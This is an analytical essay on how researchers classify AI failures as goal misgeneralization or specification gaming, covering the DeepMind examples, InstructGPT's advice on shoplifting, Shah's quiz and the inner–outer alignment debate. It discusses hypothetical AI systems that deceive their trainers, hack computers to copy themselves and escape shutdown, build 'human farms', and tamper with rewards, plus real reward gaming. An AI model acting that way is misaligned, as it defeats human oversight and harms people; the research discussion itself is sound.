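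The Gopher example involves no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the 280-billion-parameter language model ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknown variables. When a new problem had one or three unknowns, Gopher generally asked for the values it needed and then answered. When there were none, it tended to ask a redundant question first, although the prompt's instructions said to give the value once all the variables were known. A model that only copied the form of its examples would have asked two questions every time, so Gopher's behaviour with one or three unknowns is some evidence of a more general goal. But a fixed rule, "ask about each unknown, and at least once", predicts the same behaviour. Nobody has used Langosco and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices to weigh that rule against the goal.

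### Following a bad guide

The most striking failure, which nobody designed, involved the agent that visits coloured spheres. Another DeepMind team had trained it by rewarding each correct visit and penalising each wrong one. Its expert partner was only sometimes present and could disappear partway through, so the agent learned to remember the route as well as to follow the partner.

With a partner that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent repeatedly incurred penalties. Over 100 trials, it did far worse than a policy that moved at random. An agent that does nothing usually scores 0 or 1, so this agent's competence lowered its score. The same agent only got stuck when Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down.

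An extra training signal complicates the claim that the feedback was correct. Besides being rewarded for visiting spheres, the agent was scored on how well it predicted its partner's position. This gave it a reason to watch the partner, though not to follow it. Someone who counts every training signal as part of the scoring function might say the designers helped create the habit of following. Shah and colleagues disclose the extra score and do not treat it as an objection. Since the score never rewarded a wrong visit, classifying the example as misgeneralization seems right.

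### Were these only failures of capability?

In the online discussion of DeepMind's paper, one critic wrote that the examples looked like failures of capability, not of alignment. The critic argued that in the first example, the environment suddenly changes and the system has no means of adapting, so it naturally fails. In the second, the agent can keep learning and reaches the intended goal after one mistake. The third involves a language model, and the critic thought the idea of having goals applied awkwardly to it. These descriptions match Monster Gridworld, Tree Gridworld and Gopher, in that order, though the first objection fits the example with the misleading partner at least as well.

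DeepMind's definition addresses this objection in principle, because it requires that quick tuning could get the system to pursue the intended goal. But in most cases, nobody checked whether it could.

| Example | Evidence that the system could have pursued the intended goal | How far it was checked |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | The network tracks the cheese and often reaches it | Tested by outside researchers |
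| CoinRun | Brief retraining helped, but the agent may not have registered the coin | Tested by outside researchers, with mixed results |
| Yellow line | Some agents with the same training chose a line of another colour | Partly tested by outside researchers |
| Keys and Chests | The agent opens chests in both kinds of maze | Assumed from its behaviour |
| Monster Gridworld | The agent collects some apples | Assumed from its behaviour |
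| Tree Gridworld | The agent later chopped sustainably | Shown, but only after long further learning |
| Gopher | It could do the arithmetic once the user had answered | Assumed; no reported trial with a changed prompt |
| Misleading partner | The agent could observe its past rewards | Assumed |

The evidence is strongest for the corner maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels in the middle of the network that tracked the position of the cheese. By changing a single number in one of these channels, out of 32,768 at that stage of the network, they could often send the mouse to a place they chose without retraining the network. The network can find the cheese, and often does, so it has not lost the ability to pursue it.

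Two studies of CoinRun point in different directions. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained helper programs to decide when a misgeneralizing agent should hand control to an expert. A helper given the screen image called the expert at 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A helper given only the agent's internal state, taken from a layer near its output, called the expert more often when the coin was absent and seemed to react to ledges. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. If so, retraining would have to teach the agent to detect coins before it could pursue them, which stretches the meaning of "quick tuning".

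Armstrong and his colleagues nearly ran the tuning test, although they were trying to demonstrate a product. Their software proposed two possible rewards, and a person would need to supply only one bit of information to pick the right one. After 100,000 further steps of training on that reward, compared with the 200 million steps used to train the standard agent, their agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The method is proprietary, however, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the gain came from the short retraining. Together with Trinh and colleagues' finding, the result suggests that the agent lacked a useful representation of the coin but could acquire one with little further training.

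Tree Gridworld is harder to score. The agent's recovery shows that it could learn to chop sustainably, but the recovery was slow, which is evidence that it could not be quickly tuned to do so. However, an agent in a cleared forest has almost nothing to learn from, so the delay partly reflects how rarely trees grew back. The better agents in Monster Gridworld trained separately on longer episodes, so they show that the task was learnable, but not that the failed agent was close to having learned it.

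The critic's argument is strongest against the example of the misleading partner. Shah and colleagues say the agent could in principle easily notice its penalties and start exploring. But it had trained with partners that showed it the right order, and they report no test of whether it could work out an order by itself. If it could not, the example would be a capability failure under their own definition, though it would still count as goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' looser one.

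The objection plainly applies to some failures. In a presentation of their work, Langosco and colleagues give the example of a CoinRun agent whose view they corrupted by changing the contrast. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a less obvious case in the video game Pong, which it likens to CoinRun. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their vertical positions have a correlation of 99.6%. Agents that easily beat this opponent could not return the ball once the researchers hid the opponent's paddle. As in CoinRun, two things always went together in training. But the CoinRun agent went on to do something else well, whereas the Pong agents stopped playing competently, which is capability misgeneralization by the written criteria.

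Behaviour alone cannot always distinguish a lack of ability from a different goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) points out that when an agent pursues a goal it cannot reach, it can look the same as an agent wandering about. The paper discusses a method for first establishing that a system has the relevant ability and then examining how willing it is to use it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did something similar by plotting each agent's preference against its speed. Their trained agents took about 4 steps to reach an object and random ones about 96, so the plot distinguished agents that had lost their way from agents that had chosen the other object. Such a plot would have made the original demonstrations easier to defend.

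### Choosing examples by eye

Someone in the same discussion asked how much coaxing the DeepMind examples had needed. A co-author of the paper replied from memory, warning that some details were probably wrong. The co-author recalled that the example with the misleading partner had needed no coaxing, the Gopher example had worked immediately, and the two gridworlds had taken more effort.

The team built Monster Gridworld with a specific failure in mind. In some early versions, the agent dodged the monsters instead of picking up shields, so the team made the monsters faster. In others, the agent seemed to move somewhat randomly, perhaps because apples and shields were so plentiful that planning a route helped little. Tree Gridworld was meant to show the same failure in an agent that never stops learning, but the agent usually did not learn to collect shields, and the team eventually removed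 the shields.

Shah and colleagues adjusted the environments until the agents looked competent, so the clean cases of competence with a wrong goal are partly a product of this tuning. The tuning does not make the results false, but it affects what the examples can show about the criteria. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge in the paper that examples built to show the failure are little evidence of how likely it is.

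The candidates the team discarded are more informative. In one case, the team hypothesized that a language model that summarizes news articles might learn that stating real-world facts is important, and would then invent facts when summarizing essays that contained none. As the author remembered it, the model did sometimes make up facts. The team left the example out because the model seemed to be doing weird things rather than competently pursuing a misgeneralized goal. The author mentioned no score or threshold for that decision. Another curator might have kept the example and called the goal "include facts", much as the team called Gopher's goal "ask questions".

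Readers of the published examples have to judge competence in a similar way, by watching the agents, and Shah and colleagues strongly recommend viewing the videos alongside the paper. On the page that hosts the videos, they label the CoinRun and Monster Gridworld clips as cherry-picked and link to randomly selected ones. The clips of the misleading partner were randomly selected. This is a fair way to present the videos, and the CoinRun and Monster Gridworld results also rest on averages over many episodes. But averages of apples, shields and coins do not show whether an agent looks purposeful, which the team judged by watching it.

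Another participant in the discussion concluded that systems can misgeneralize while staying surprisingly competent, but usually do not. The author agreed about current systems but expected this to change as systems became more capable. The author added that language models in strange situations still looked competent in some respects, but behaved so oddly that the team had trouble attributing any simple goal to them.

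## InstructGPT, the example its authors could not place

One language model did behave as if it had a simple goal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT warned that no method was guaranteed and then gave a paragraph of practical advice. GPT-3, the model OpenAI had started from, answered the same question with a list of other questions, such as how to get away with murder. The training had clearly made the model better at answering questions, including one that a harmless assistant should presumably have declined.

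Shah and colleagues included this answer in their paper on goal misgeneralization but could not decide whether it belonged there. They also asked one of InstructGPT's authors about it. One of Shah's colleagues on the paper, Krakovna, curates the gaming list.

### From rankings to rewards

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, to write sample answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The labelers then ranked between four and nine of the resulting models' outputs for each prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model would score highly. This last stage used about 31,000 customer prompts and no human ratings.

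The reward model gives each answer a number *r*. Its training fits those numbers to the labelers' choices, so that

P(a labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

The difference between two rewards is therefore the logarithm of the odds that a labeler prefers one answer to the other. Because the reward model is trained on rankings, it learns which answer labelers preferred, but not whether they thought that answer was acceptable.

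### Too few harmful questions, or helpfulness first

Shah and colleagues speculate that InstructGPT had little training on harmful questions. Feedback on its answers to harmless questions would fit the goal "give an informative answer" just as well as "give an informative answer unless it would cause harm". On this account, the feedback was correct, but the question about stealing was a new kind of situation, in which the model competently followed the wrong one of the two goals.

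Ouyang and colleagues' figures give this some support. They report sensitive content in 6.9% of the training prompts for the reward model and 0.9% of those for the sample answers. When choosing labelers, they counted anything that could provoke strong negative feelings as sensitive, including political content, so requests for help with a crime were probably much rarer. But 6.9% of about 33,000 prompts is roughly 2,300, and even a small share of those could be hundreds of harmful requests. That might still be too few, because agents in the rebuilt cheese maze kept going to the corner until doing so was wrong in about 10% of their training levels.

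The case for specification gaming rests on OpenAI's instructions to the labelers, who were told to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data. A labeler who followed that instruction would probably have ranked good advice on stealing above a refusal. The scores would then have been wrong by the standard of harmlessness, and the model would have learned to do what earned high scores. Shah and colleagues raise this objection themselves and accept that, if it is right, the example is not goal misgeneralization.

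In the appendix that contains the answer about stealing from a grocery store, Ouyang and colleagues attribute the model's readiness to follow harmful instructions to their having prioritized helpfulness in the training data. They also knew that poor generalization could explain a failure, because they use that explanation elsewhere in the paper. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it generalized badly to false premises because few training prompts contained them. They explain its habit of hedging on simple questions by their instruction to reward humility about what one knows. For the grocery store answer, they chose the explanation based on instructions. They did not test it, but they knew the training process far better than outsiders did, and their explanation is the best evidence on either side.

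### Two sets of instructions

OpenAI reversed the priorities when labelers evaluated the finished models. Ouyang and colleagues explain that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about. Their paper includes an excerpt from the evaluation instructions but only summarizes the training instructions, which changed during the project.

| | While producing training data | In the final evaluation |
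|---|---|---|
| First priority | Helpfulness to the user | Truthfulness and harmlessness, for most tasks |
| Likely ranking of advice on stealing | Above a refusal | Below a refusal |

The evaluation instructions list not promoting illegal activity as an example of harmless behaviour. As an exception, a labeler should choose the more helpful output if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. Advice on stealing is more helpful to a would-be thief than a refusal is. The instructions leave labelers to judge how much less harmless it is, but few would call the difference slight.

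The reversal looks like a standard case of a gap between the ideal objective and the scoring function, except that OpenAI created the gap knowingly. Shah and colleagues describe specification gaming as the result of a flaw that the designers did not foresee, but Ouyang and colleagues foresaw this one. They write that they allowed the model to produce harmful outputs when a user asked for them. Teaching it to refuse would have meant deciding what to refuse, which might need to vary between applications, and might also have made it turn down innocent requests. They left the problem for later work.

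The answer is more accurately described as a known drawback of a compromise than as a case where nothing went wrong, like the wolf classifier that its designers had deliberately trained on snow. That second reading seems too generous, because Ouyang and colleagues also call the model's tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps its greatest limitation. Neither list has an obvious place for a known drawback, although no critic seems to have objected to the example on this ground.

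### "Possible" in the heading, certain in the table

Shah and colleagues head their discussion "Possible example: InstructGPT". They report in a footnote that one of InstructGPT's authors guessed that labelers had probably disagreed about whether an informative reply to a harmful question was better than the alternative, which would have made the rewards noisy. They conclude that it is "still unclear" whether the case is goal misgeneralization.

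They are less careful in the rest of the paper. A summary table lists the intended goal as "Be helpful, truthful, and harmless" and the misgeneralized goal as "Be informative, even when harmful", without marking this row as less certain than the other four. In the introduction, they count InstructGPT among the examples found "in the wild", meaning that nobody designed them to show the failure. In the section on related work, they claim two such examples as one of the paper's advances over earlier research. Without InstructGPT there is only one, the agent that followed a misleading partner.

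The paper also presents its examples as meeting all three of its practical requirements, one of which is a near-optimal score on some non-trivial task. For InstructGPT, it gives a single answer and no score. The table lists answering questions and using grammar as the model's capabilities, but the formal definition requires that the model could also have pursued the intended goal, which here includes recognizing and declining a harmful request.

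Ouyang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that quick tuning could have produced refusals. When they told InstructGPT to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, and this advantage disappeared without the instruction. Changing the prompt was therefore enough to make the model less harmful in one respect. But continuing a sentence politely is a different task from refusing a user's request, so this result does not show that quick tuning would have worked.

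### What the labelers would have preferred

In a post accompanying their paper, the DeepMind team proposed settling the matter by asking whether the labelers would have preferred a polite refusal to the model's answer. If so, the case is goal misgeneralization, and if not, it is specification gaming.

This counterfactual test is sensible when the labelers agree, because training may never have produced a refusal for them to rank, and the test supplies the missing comparison. Refusals could easily have been missing from InstructGPT's rankings. Most of the rankings compared outputs from models that had only learned to imitate sample answers, and OpenAI was still exploring how to train refusals. If every output for a question about stealing gave advice, a labeler who disapproved of all of them could only rank one piece of advice against another.

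The test works less well if the labelers were split, as the InstructGPT author guessed. In the invented votes below, ten labelers each choose between the advice on stealing and a polite refusal. The third column shows the difference in reward between the two responses if the reward model learns the labelers' odds exactly.

| Invented vote (refusal–advice) | Result of the test by majority | Reward for refusal minus reward for advice | Chance that one labeler, picked at random, favours the advice |
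|---|---|---|---|
| 9–1 | Goal misgeneralization | +2.20 | 10% |
| 6–4 | Goal misgeneralization | +0.41 | 40% |
| 5–5 | No answer | 0 | 50% |
| 4–6 | Specification gaming | −0.41 | 60% |
| 1–9 | Specification gaming | −2.20 | 90% |

The first and last rows are easy to classify. In the middle rows, the example can move from one category to the other if two labelers change their minds, even though the model's answer stays the same and the reward hardly changes. Deciding by majority is also an assumption, since the DeepMind team did not explain how to combine conflicting preferences.

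The middle rows matter more because, to save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons. Suppose that training included three questions like the one about stealing, each with a refusal among the outputs, and that one labeler from the 6–4 group ranked each. The chance that at least two of the three rankings would favour the advice is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

So in about a third of such cases, most of the recorded feedback would reward the advice even though most labelers preferred the refusal. The failure would be goal misgeneralization under the counterfactual test, but someone following DeepMind's course workbook would check whether the training data was incorrect and, from the same records, classify the failure as specification gaming.

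A 5–5 vote is also hard to classify. Neither behaviour gets more reward on average, so the feedback doesn't favour either one, which makes it resemble underspecified feedback. But underspecified feedback is supposed to be correct, and here half of the rankings are wrong whichever behaviour OpenAI wanted. The written criteria cover feedback that is wrong and feedback that is correct but incomplete, but not feedback that contradicts itself.

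How much the labelers disagreed about harmful questions is unknown. Across all prompts, two training labelers agreed 72.6% of the time. If every comparison had divided the labelers in the same proportion, the split would have been about 84 to 16, close to the easy rows of the table. Questions about crime were probably more divisive. OpenAI had chosen labelers partly for their ability to spot sensitive content and then told them to put helpfulness first, so they had reasons to lean both ways.

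Two further details can change the result of the test. The first is which instructions the imagined labelers follow. The same ten people might vote 3–7 under the training instructions and 8–2 under the evaluation instructions (these votes are invented too). The training instructions seem the right choice, because they shaped the rewards the model learned from. The evaluation instructions indicate what OpenAI ideally wanted, and if the two votes differ, that difference is a flaw in the scoring function.

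The second detail is the wording of the refusal. The DeepMind team specified only that it should be polite. A refusal that mentioned a local food bank might outscore the advice even if a curt one did not. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the scoring function is at fault if the *best-scoring* behaviour is undesirable, so a fair test would use the most appealing refusal anyone could write.

### The reward model in between

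Even a unanimous vote by the labelers might not settle the classification, because the reward model, rather than the labelers, scored InstructGPT's answers during reinforcement learning. Suppose all ten labelers would have preferred a refusal, but the reward model was trained on so few harmful questions that it gave the advice a higher score. As with the robot that fooled its goal classifier, the failure would then be specification gaming if one looks at the language model alone, and goal misgeneralization if one treats the two models as a single system.

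The reward model could realistically have made such an error. In one experiment, Ouyang and colleagues' reward models correctly predicted about 72% of the choices made by labelers whose data they were trained on, and about 70% of those made by other labelers. Much of the error must come from disagreement among the labelers, but some may come from the models themselves.

Someone with access to the reward model could check by using it to score the advice on stealing and several refusals. This would be more informative than asking labelers years later what they would have preferred. It would also partly answer the objection that hypothetical rewards cannot have caused anything. Neither paper reports such a comparison.

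### How later writers treat the doubt

Other writers who repeat the example tend to leave out the doubt. *Misalignment Risks*, a chapter section in an online textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, presents the case simply as a failure of generalization. It says that developers intended language models to be helpful while avoiding harm, but the models learned to always provide informative responses. This description closely resembles the row in Shah and colleagues' table, but the only source cited for it is Ouyang and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers, who give a different explanation.

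Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call the example speculative and describe goal misgeneralization as Shah and colleagues' conjecture. But they add "rather than reward misspecification", which makes it sound as though Shah and colleagues had chosen between the two classifications. They also say the developers did not intend the model to answer the harmful questions. That is hard to reconcile with Ouyang and colleagues' statement that they allowed such answers, and Ngo and colleagues do not mention the labelers' instructions.

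*CoinRun*, by Armstrong and his co-authors, opens with several illustrations of goal misgeneralization, including a language model so helpful that it explains how to hotwire a car. The paper does not name InstructGPT, and its footnote cites a page about a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals. If the model normally refused such requests, its training had presumably rewarded refusal, which would make it a better candidate for misgeneralization than InstructGPT. Armstrong and his co-authors express no doubt about the classification. The same passage uses the story of a tank classifier that learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks, a story Gwern concluded was probably untrue.

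Hadshar (2023) is much more sceptical in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*. She cites Shah and colleagues but describes the known examples of goal misgeneralization as sparse and open to interpretation. She also states that all those she found came from demonstrations rather than deployed systems. OpenAI's customers were using InstructGPT, so she evidently did not count it. Her definition would make it hard to include, because it requires the wrong goal to be *perfectly* correlated with the intended one in training. A single ranking that favoured a refusal over harmful advice would break the correlation.

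Hadshar also quotes an interview in which Krakovna calls the classification of some language model examples "a bit of a judgment call". The remark applies to InstructGPT only by analogy, since Krakovna was talking about whether a failure was specification gaming or a lack of capability. In the same interview, she explains that systems in the misgeneralization examples generalize in a coherent but unwanted way, and may just be following a wrong heuristic. For InstructGPT, that heuristic could be "Be informative, even when harmful".

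Two of Shah's co-authors, Zachary Kenton and Krakovna, later helped to write the safety chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). The chapter describes the advice on stealing as a harm that went against the designers' intention, but does not classify it as either specification gaming or goal misgeneralization. Its example of goal misgeneralization in language models is Gopher's redundant questions. Kenton, Krakovna and their colleagues do not explain the choice, so it is only weak evidence that they had lost confidence in the InstructGPT example. That example has since also served as a quiz item for researchers.

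Their chapter does distinguish the remedies. For specification gaming, it recommends better feedback, including better instructions for raters. For goal misgeneralization, it recommends finding new inputs on which the system behaves badly. The order of these two steps would have mattered for InstructGPT. If OpenAI had added thousands of questions about crime to the training data while still telling labelers to put helpfulness first, the new data might well have taught the model to give better criminal advice.

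## How researchers sort cases when asked, and the rules they might be using

Alignment researchers do not sort failures consistently either, at least when they answer quickly. Rohin Shah, joint first author of DeepMind's paper on goal misgeneralization, described two failures to more than ten full-time alignment researchers and asked whether each was outer misalignment, inner misalignment or ambiguous. In the paper, outer misalignment corresponds to specification gaming and inner misalignment to goal misgeneralization. Shah published the result a few months later, in January 2023.

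### Two versions of one failure

Both scenarios concern an AI system that writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Programmers tell the system what they want, check each pull request, and merge the useful ones into the program. The system gets a reward for each merge. During training, the programmers always judge usefulness correctly. After deployment, the system builds "human farms", where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that only add useless print statements.

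The plain version ends there. The deceptive version adds that the system was already planning to take over the world, noticed it was in training, and wrote useful pull requests to trick the programmers.

Most of the researchers called the plain version outer misalignment, and almost all called the deceptive version inner misalignment. But the deceptive version is only one way the plain version could come about, so anyone who is sure the deceptive version is inner misalignment should call the plain version either inner or ambiguous.

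Shah gave no exact numbers, but the two majorities must overlap. If six of ten people had called the plain version outer and nine had called the deceptive version inner, at least five would have given both answers. The quiz was informal, and the researchers changed their minds fairly quickly once they discussed it. Shah was much less confident that they would confuse the terms if they had time to think.

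One reader questioned whether the deceptive version only adds detail. It mentions human farms but not what happens in them, so the reader suggested that the system might no longer have been trying to get pull requests merged. Shah replied that he had meant the system to have the same goal in both versions, and that no respondent had given a change of goal as a reason when he pointed out the inconsistency.

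### Why the answers clash

Shah's best-fitting explanation is that people classify a failure by the part of the story they hear. If a description covers only the training process, they call the failure outer, and if it covers how the trained system thinks, they call it inner. This rule predicts both majorities, but it would be a poor way to classify failures, because in most of them a training process produced a bad system, which then did some thinking.

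People may also have been using "inner" to mean "deceptive". That would explain their answer to the deceptive version, but then they should have called the plain version ambiguous, since it leaves open whether the system was deceiving anyone.

Two other explanations make the answers more reasonable. The researchers may have assumed that Shah had told them everything relevant, and so that the system was not deceptive if the story didn't mention deception. Or they may have thought deception unlikely. Someone who gave it a 1% chance could reasonably call the plain version "outer", but at 30% "ambiguous" would be the better answer. Shah doubted both explanations. He thought it normal to describe an AI system's behaviour without its reasoning, which nobody understands well, and he expected most researchers to find the deceptive story reasonably likely. One reader, however, said he had thought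 the plain version ambiguous but much more likely to be outer.

Another reader blamed the format. The plain version seemed obviously outer to him, so he reasoned that people expecting an ordinary quiz would assume the deceptive version was inner. They also might not want to accuse a respected colleague of asking a trick question. Giving half the group the deceptive version first would have tested this explanation, but Shah did not report doing so.

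Even the readers who answered Shah consistently disagreed with each other. One called both versions outer, labelling the second "deceptive outer misalignment". Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, called both inner. A third reader thought both were ambiguous but leaned towards blaming a badly specified reward, and a fourth thought each was a failure of both kinds. The inconsistency may have been a slip that a few minutes of discussion could correct, but correcting it would not have made the readers agree.

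### The merge button

Shah and colleagues had already classified a very similar story in their paper on goal misgeneralization, published three months before the quiz results. Their story, which is more detailed than the quiz scenarios, is about the programming assistant that wants people to click "merge". After reading about the world on the internet, the assistant understands that it is a neural network and that researchers will shut it down if it misbehaves catastrophically. It then hacks into other computers to run copies of itself, and the copies steal the money for the bribes.

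Shah and colleagues present the human farms example as goal misgeneralization, but most of the quiz group classified the plain version as specification gaming. The rewards differ, though: the paper's depends on which pull requests programmers think better implement a feature, while the quiz's depends on whether someone merges the system's work. This makes it easier to argue that the designers in the quiz version rewarded the wrong thing and the system gave them what they had asked for.

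The difference could explain why someone would, on reflection, classify the quiz scenario as outer misalignment. But it doesn't explain why some of the researchers changed their answer when Shah added deception, since the reward stayed the same.

### DeepMind's classification quiz

DeepMind later added a classification quiz by Krakovna to Shah and Krakovna's workbook for *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team*. The quiz uses the two questions from the workbook's table and has four examples from real systems. The workbook doesn't include answers, so the answers in the table below come only from applying those questions.

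| Quiz example | Incorrect training data? | Competent towards a goal? | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent playing Qbert keeps luring an enemy off a cliff to earn extra lives | Yes | Yes | Specification gaming |
| InstructGPT explains how to break into a neighbour's house | Unclear | Yes | It depends |
| GPT-3 fails to repeat an odd token | Probably not | No | Capability misgeneralization |
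| A robot arm flips a Lego block instead of stacking it | Yes | Yes | Specification gaming |

The quiz gives the goal in Qbert as jumping on all the cubes to change their colour, but the score rewarded something else. So the answer is the same whether or not the agent exploited a bug, which published accounts differ on.

The third example comes from 2023 work by Rumbelow and Watkins, who searched for tokens that would make a language model misbehave. A token is a chunk of text that the model handles as a single unit. When a user asked GPT-3 to repeat one of the tokens they found, it returned something different. It is hard to name a goal that this serves, though someone might point out that the model was still writing fluent text. As with the agent that got stuck near the top of its map, the classification depends on which tasks count as trivial.

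InstructGPT seems to be the reason for the "it depends" option. But more information might not settle how to classify this example if the labelers were evenly split over harmful questions.

The quiz and DeepMind's earlier article on specification gaming cite different sources for the Lego example. The article cites a 2017 paper by Popov and colleagues, while the quiz cites a 2018 bug report for OpenAI Gym, a collection of training environments. The gaming list cites a 2018 Gym bug report for another entry, the robot arm that moved a table instead of the block on it, so the quiz's citation probably comes from the wrong row.

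The quiz, on the other hand, describes the reward more accurately than the article by Krakovna and colleagues does, because it correctly describes a threshold. In a discussion of the article, a reader asked why the arm had not put the red block upside down on top of the blue one, which would have raised its bottom face even higher. One of the article's authors replied that the reward did not increase with height. The arm got a fixed bonus for grasping the block with its bottom face above 3 cm, and flipping the block was the easiest way to get the bonus. The example is specification gaming under either description.

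If these answers are right, the quiz has no clear example of goal misgeneralization. The only candidate is InstructGPT, the one example that DeepMind's researchers could not classify.

### Sorting by objectives

Shah thought the researchers in his quiz had a sensible rule available to them. He discussed three that would each have given consistent answers, though he had objections to all of them.

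One possible rule is to compare the ideal, design and revealed objectives, as Shah and colleagues do. Applying it to the human farms example requires knowing the design objective. If that was how well a pull request implements the feature, as judged by a programmer, the system pursued something else and the failure is inner. If it was the probability that a programmer would merge the pull request, the system did very well and the failure is outer. Both objectives gave the same rewards throughout training, because the programmers merged only useful work.

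Even someone who knew every reward the system received would have to decide what reward the farms "would have" earned before classifying the case. One could imagine the programmers judging the farms in several ways, such as examining the code in their offices as usual or clicking a button as prisoners. In CoinRun, by contrast, a short piece of code rewards touching the coin wherever it is, so everyone agrees on what reward it would give in a new level.

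Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) gives a version of this rule based only on behaviour. Competent but undesirable behaviour in the new environment is an outer failure if it gets high reward under the original reward function and an inner failure if it gets low reward. This is essentially the quick test that Langosco and colleagues use. Ngo includes the word "undesirable" because a system could earn little reward while doing what people want, and it would be odd to call that system misaligned.

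Ngo's rule works well when the new environment resembles the old one, for example when a Go program that trained against other programs plays a person. He thinks large changes in the environment matter most, but points out that after one there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward function, so the two categories become harder to tell apart.

Reward tampering is also hard to classify under this rule. An agent that hacks the computer holding its reward function gets high reward from the altered function, but the original would have given it almost none. Researchers disagree about where tampering belongs, and Ngo puts it in its own category.

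### Sorting by the feedback that the system received

Under Shah's next rule, a failure is outer if the feedback on the actual training data was bad, and inner if that feedback was good but the system generalized badly. This rule does not require anyone to imagine how programmers would have judged a human farm, because no farm appeared in training.

It also fits the available remedies better. Designers can correct the feedback after an outer failure and vary the training situations after an inner one. The objective-based rule can lead them to make a useless repair. If a scoring function gives wrong scores only in situations that never arise in training, as with the hypothetical boat that never found the lagoon, correcting the function will produce the same system.

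But someone still has to define good feedback. Shah compared two definitions:

| Meaning of "good feedback" | Plain version | Deceptive version |
|---|---|---|
| It rewards good outputs and does not reward bad ones | Inner | Inner |
| It rewards good outputs only if the system chose them for good reasons | Ambiguous | Outer |

Under the stricter definition, the programmers gave bad feedback whenever they rewarded a useful pull request that the system had written to trick them. That makes the deceptive version an outer failure, the opposite of what nearly all the researchers said.

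The rule can also depend on hypothetical rewards. Suppose a programmer asks for a feature that would create a security hole, and the system writes it and is rewarded. Whether that reward was good feedback may depend on what reward the system would have received for leaving the feature out. The InstructGPT case raises the same kind of question, which is whether the labelers would have preferred a polite refusal.

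A reader objected that the rule leaves out a system that has good feedback, meets no new kind of situation and still causes a disaster during training. Shah proposed choosing the moment when the system begins to carry out its plan, and treating everything before it as training and everything after it as the test. DeepMind's researchers had divided Tree Gridworld in a similar way. When another reader pointed out that the later situations might be identical to earlier ones, Shah agreed that "generalization" would then be a misleading word, but thought the case too unlikely to matter.

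### Sorting by root cause

Many failures involve both slightly wrong feedback and bad generalization. *Outer vs inner misalignment* proposes classifying them by the main cause of the misbehaviour. A failure is outer if that cause is incorrect training rewards, and inner if it is the system's inductive biases.

Ngo suggests measuring this by how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. Researchers have techniques for estimating how much each piece of training data contributed to an output. The failure is clearly outer if a few easily corrected pieces had a large effect, and clearly inner if the system tended so strongly to misbehave that changing the rewards would hardly have helped.

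In CoinRun training, a reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level would have arrived at almost the same moment, so changing the reward could not have taught the agent which of the two mattered. Moving the coin did teach it that, so the measure would class the failure as inner.

Shah thought the rule was generally an improvement for intuitive purposes but hard to make precise, because a failure often has no single root cause. The boundary between inner and outer failures can also move as technology improves. At present, rewards normally depend only on what a system does. If researchers learned to reward or penalize its internal activity, they could prevent some deceptive systems by changing the rewards, and those failures would then count as outer by Ngo's measure. Ngo sees this as an advantage, because outer failures are easier to see and correct. But two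 identical failures, some years apart, could then belong in different categories.

### Is every failure to generalize an outer failure?

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, had argued in 2020 that many supposed inner failures are really outer ones. He started from a definition of outer alignment that he attributed to Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers who introduced the outer–inner distinction. Let π be a policy, meaning a complete rule for how the system acts, and let r₁, r₂ and so on be the rewards it receives. The best policy is

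π* = the policy π that maximizes E[r₁ + r₂ + … | π]

where E is the average over the training situations. Training is outer aligned if π* does what the designers want.

Suppose training produces a policy that later turns against its designers. If the policy earned the highest possible reward in training, then at least one of the best policies is unaligned, which is an outer failure by definition. If it did not, training failed to find a better policy. An inner failure can therefore occur in an outer-aligned system only because the search for a good policy was imperfect. So a system that behaves perfectly in training in order to deceive its designers is an outer failure.

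Wentworth illustrated the argument with human evolution, which "trained" people to reproduce. Birth control pills did not exist in the ancestral environment, so wanting them could not have reduced how many children anyone had there. He called their modern use an outer failure, because success in the old environment was a poor guide to success in the new one. He called masturbation an inner failure, because it was available all along and presumably wasted a little effort, but evolution did not remove it.

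Ngo objected that designers can never simulate every dangerous situation in advance, so under this definition almost any problem that first appears after deployment is an outer failure. He added that researchers had introduced the term "inner alignment" to identify a particular kind of failure to generalize, and that classifying those failures as outer defeated the term's purpose.

Hubinger replied that Wentworth had misread his definition, and that he had meant the average to cover all data, including what the system would encounter after deployment. By his definition, an objective is outer aligned if every model that is optimal for it, given perfect training and unlimited data, is aligned. The reward in CoinRun is outer aligned, because with unlimited data the agent would encounter coins in every position and the best policy would collect them. Deception is also always an inner failure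 by this definition, since a deceptive system must eventually do something that scores badly.

Wentworth answered that unlimited data does not remove the problem if the training and deployment data have different proportions. His example was a program that diagnoses cancer from scans that are not enough for a certain diagnosis. Suppose that 60% of patients with a certain scan have cancer in the training hospital, but only 20% in the clinic that later uses the program (these figures are invented). The best answer in training is "cancer", which will be wrong for 80% of such patients in the clinic. More scans from the training hospital would not change that answer.

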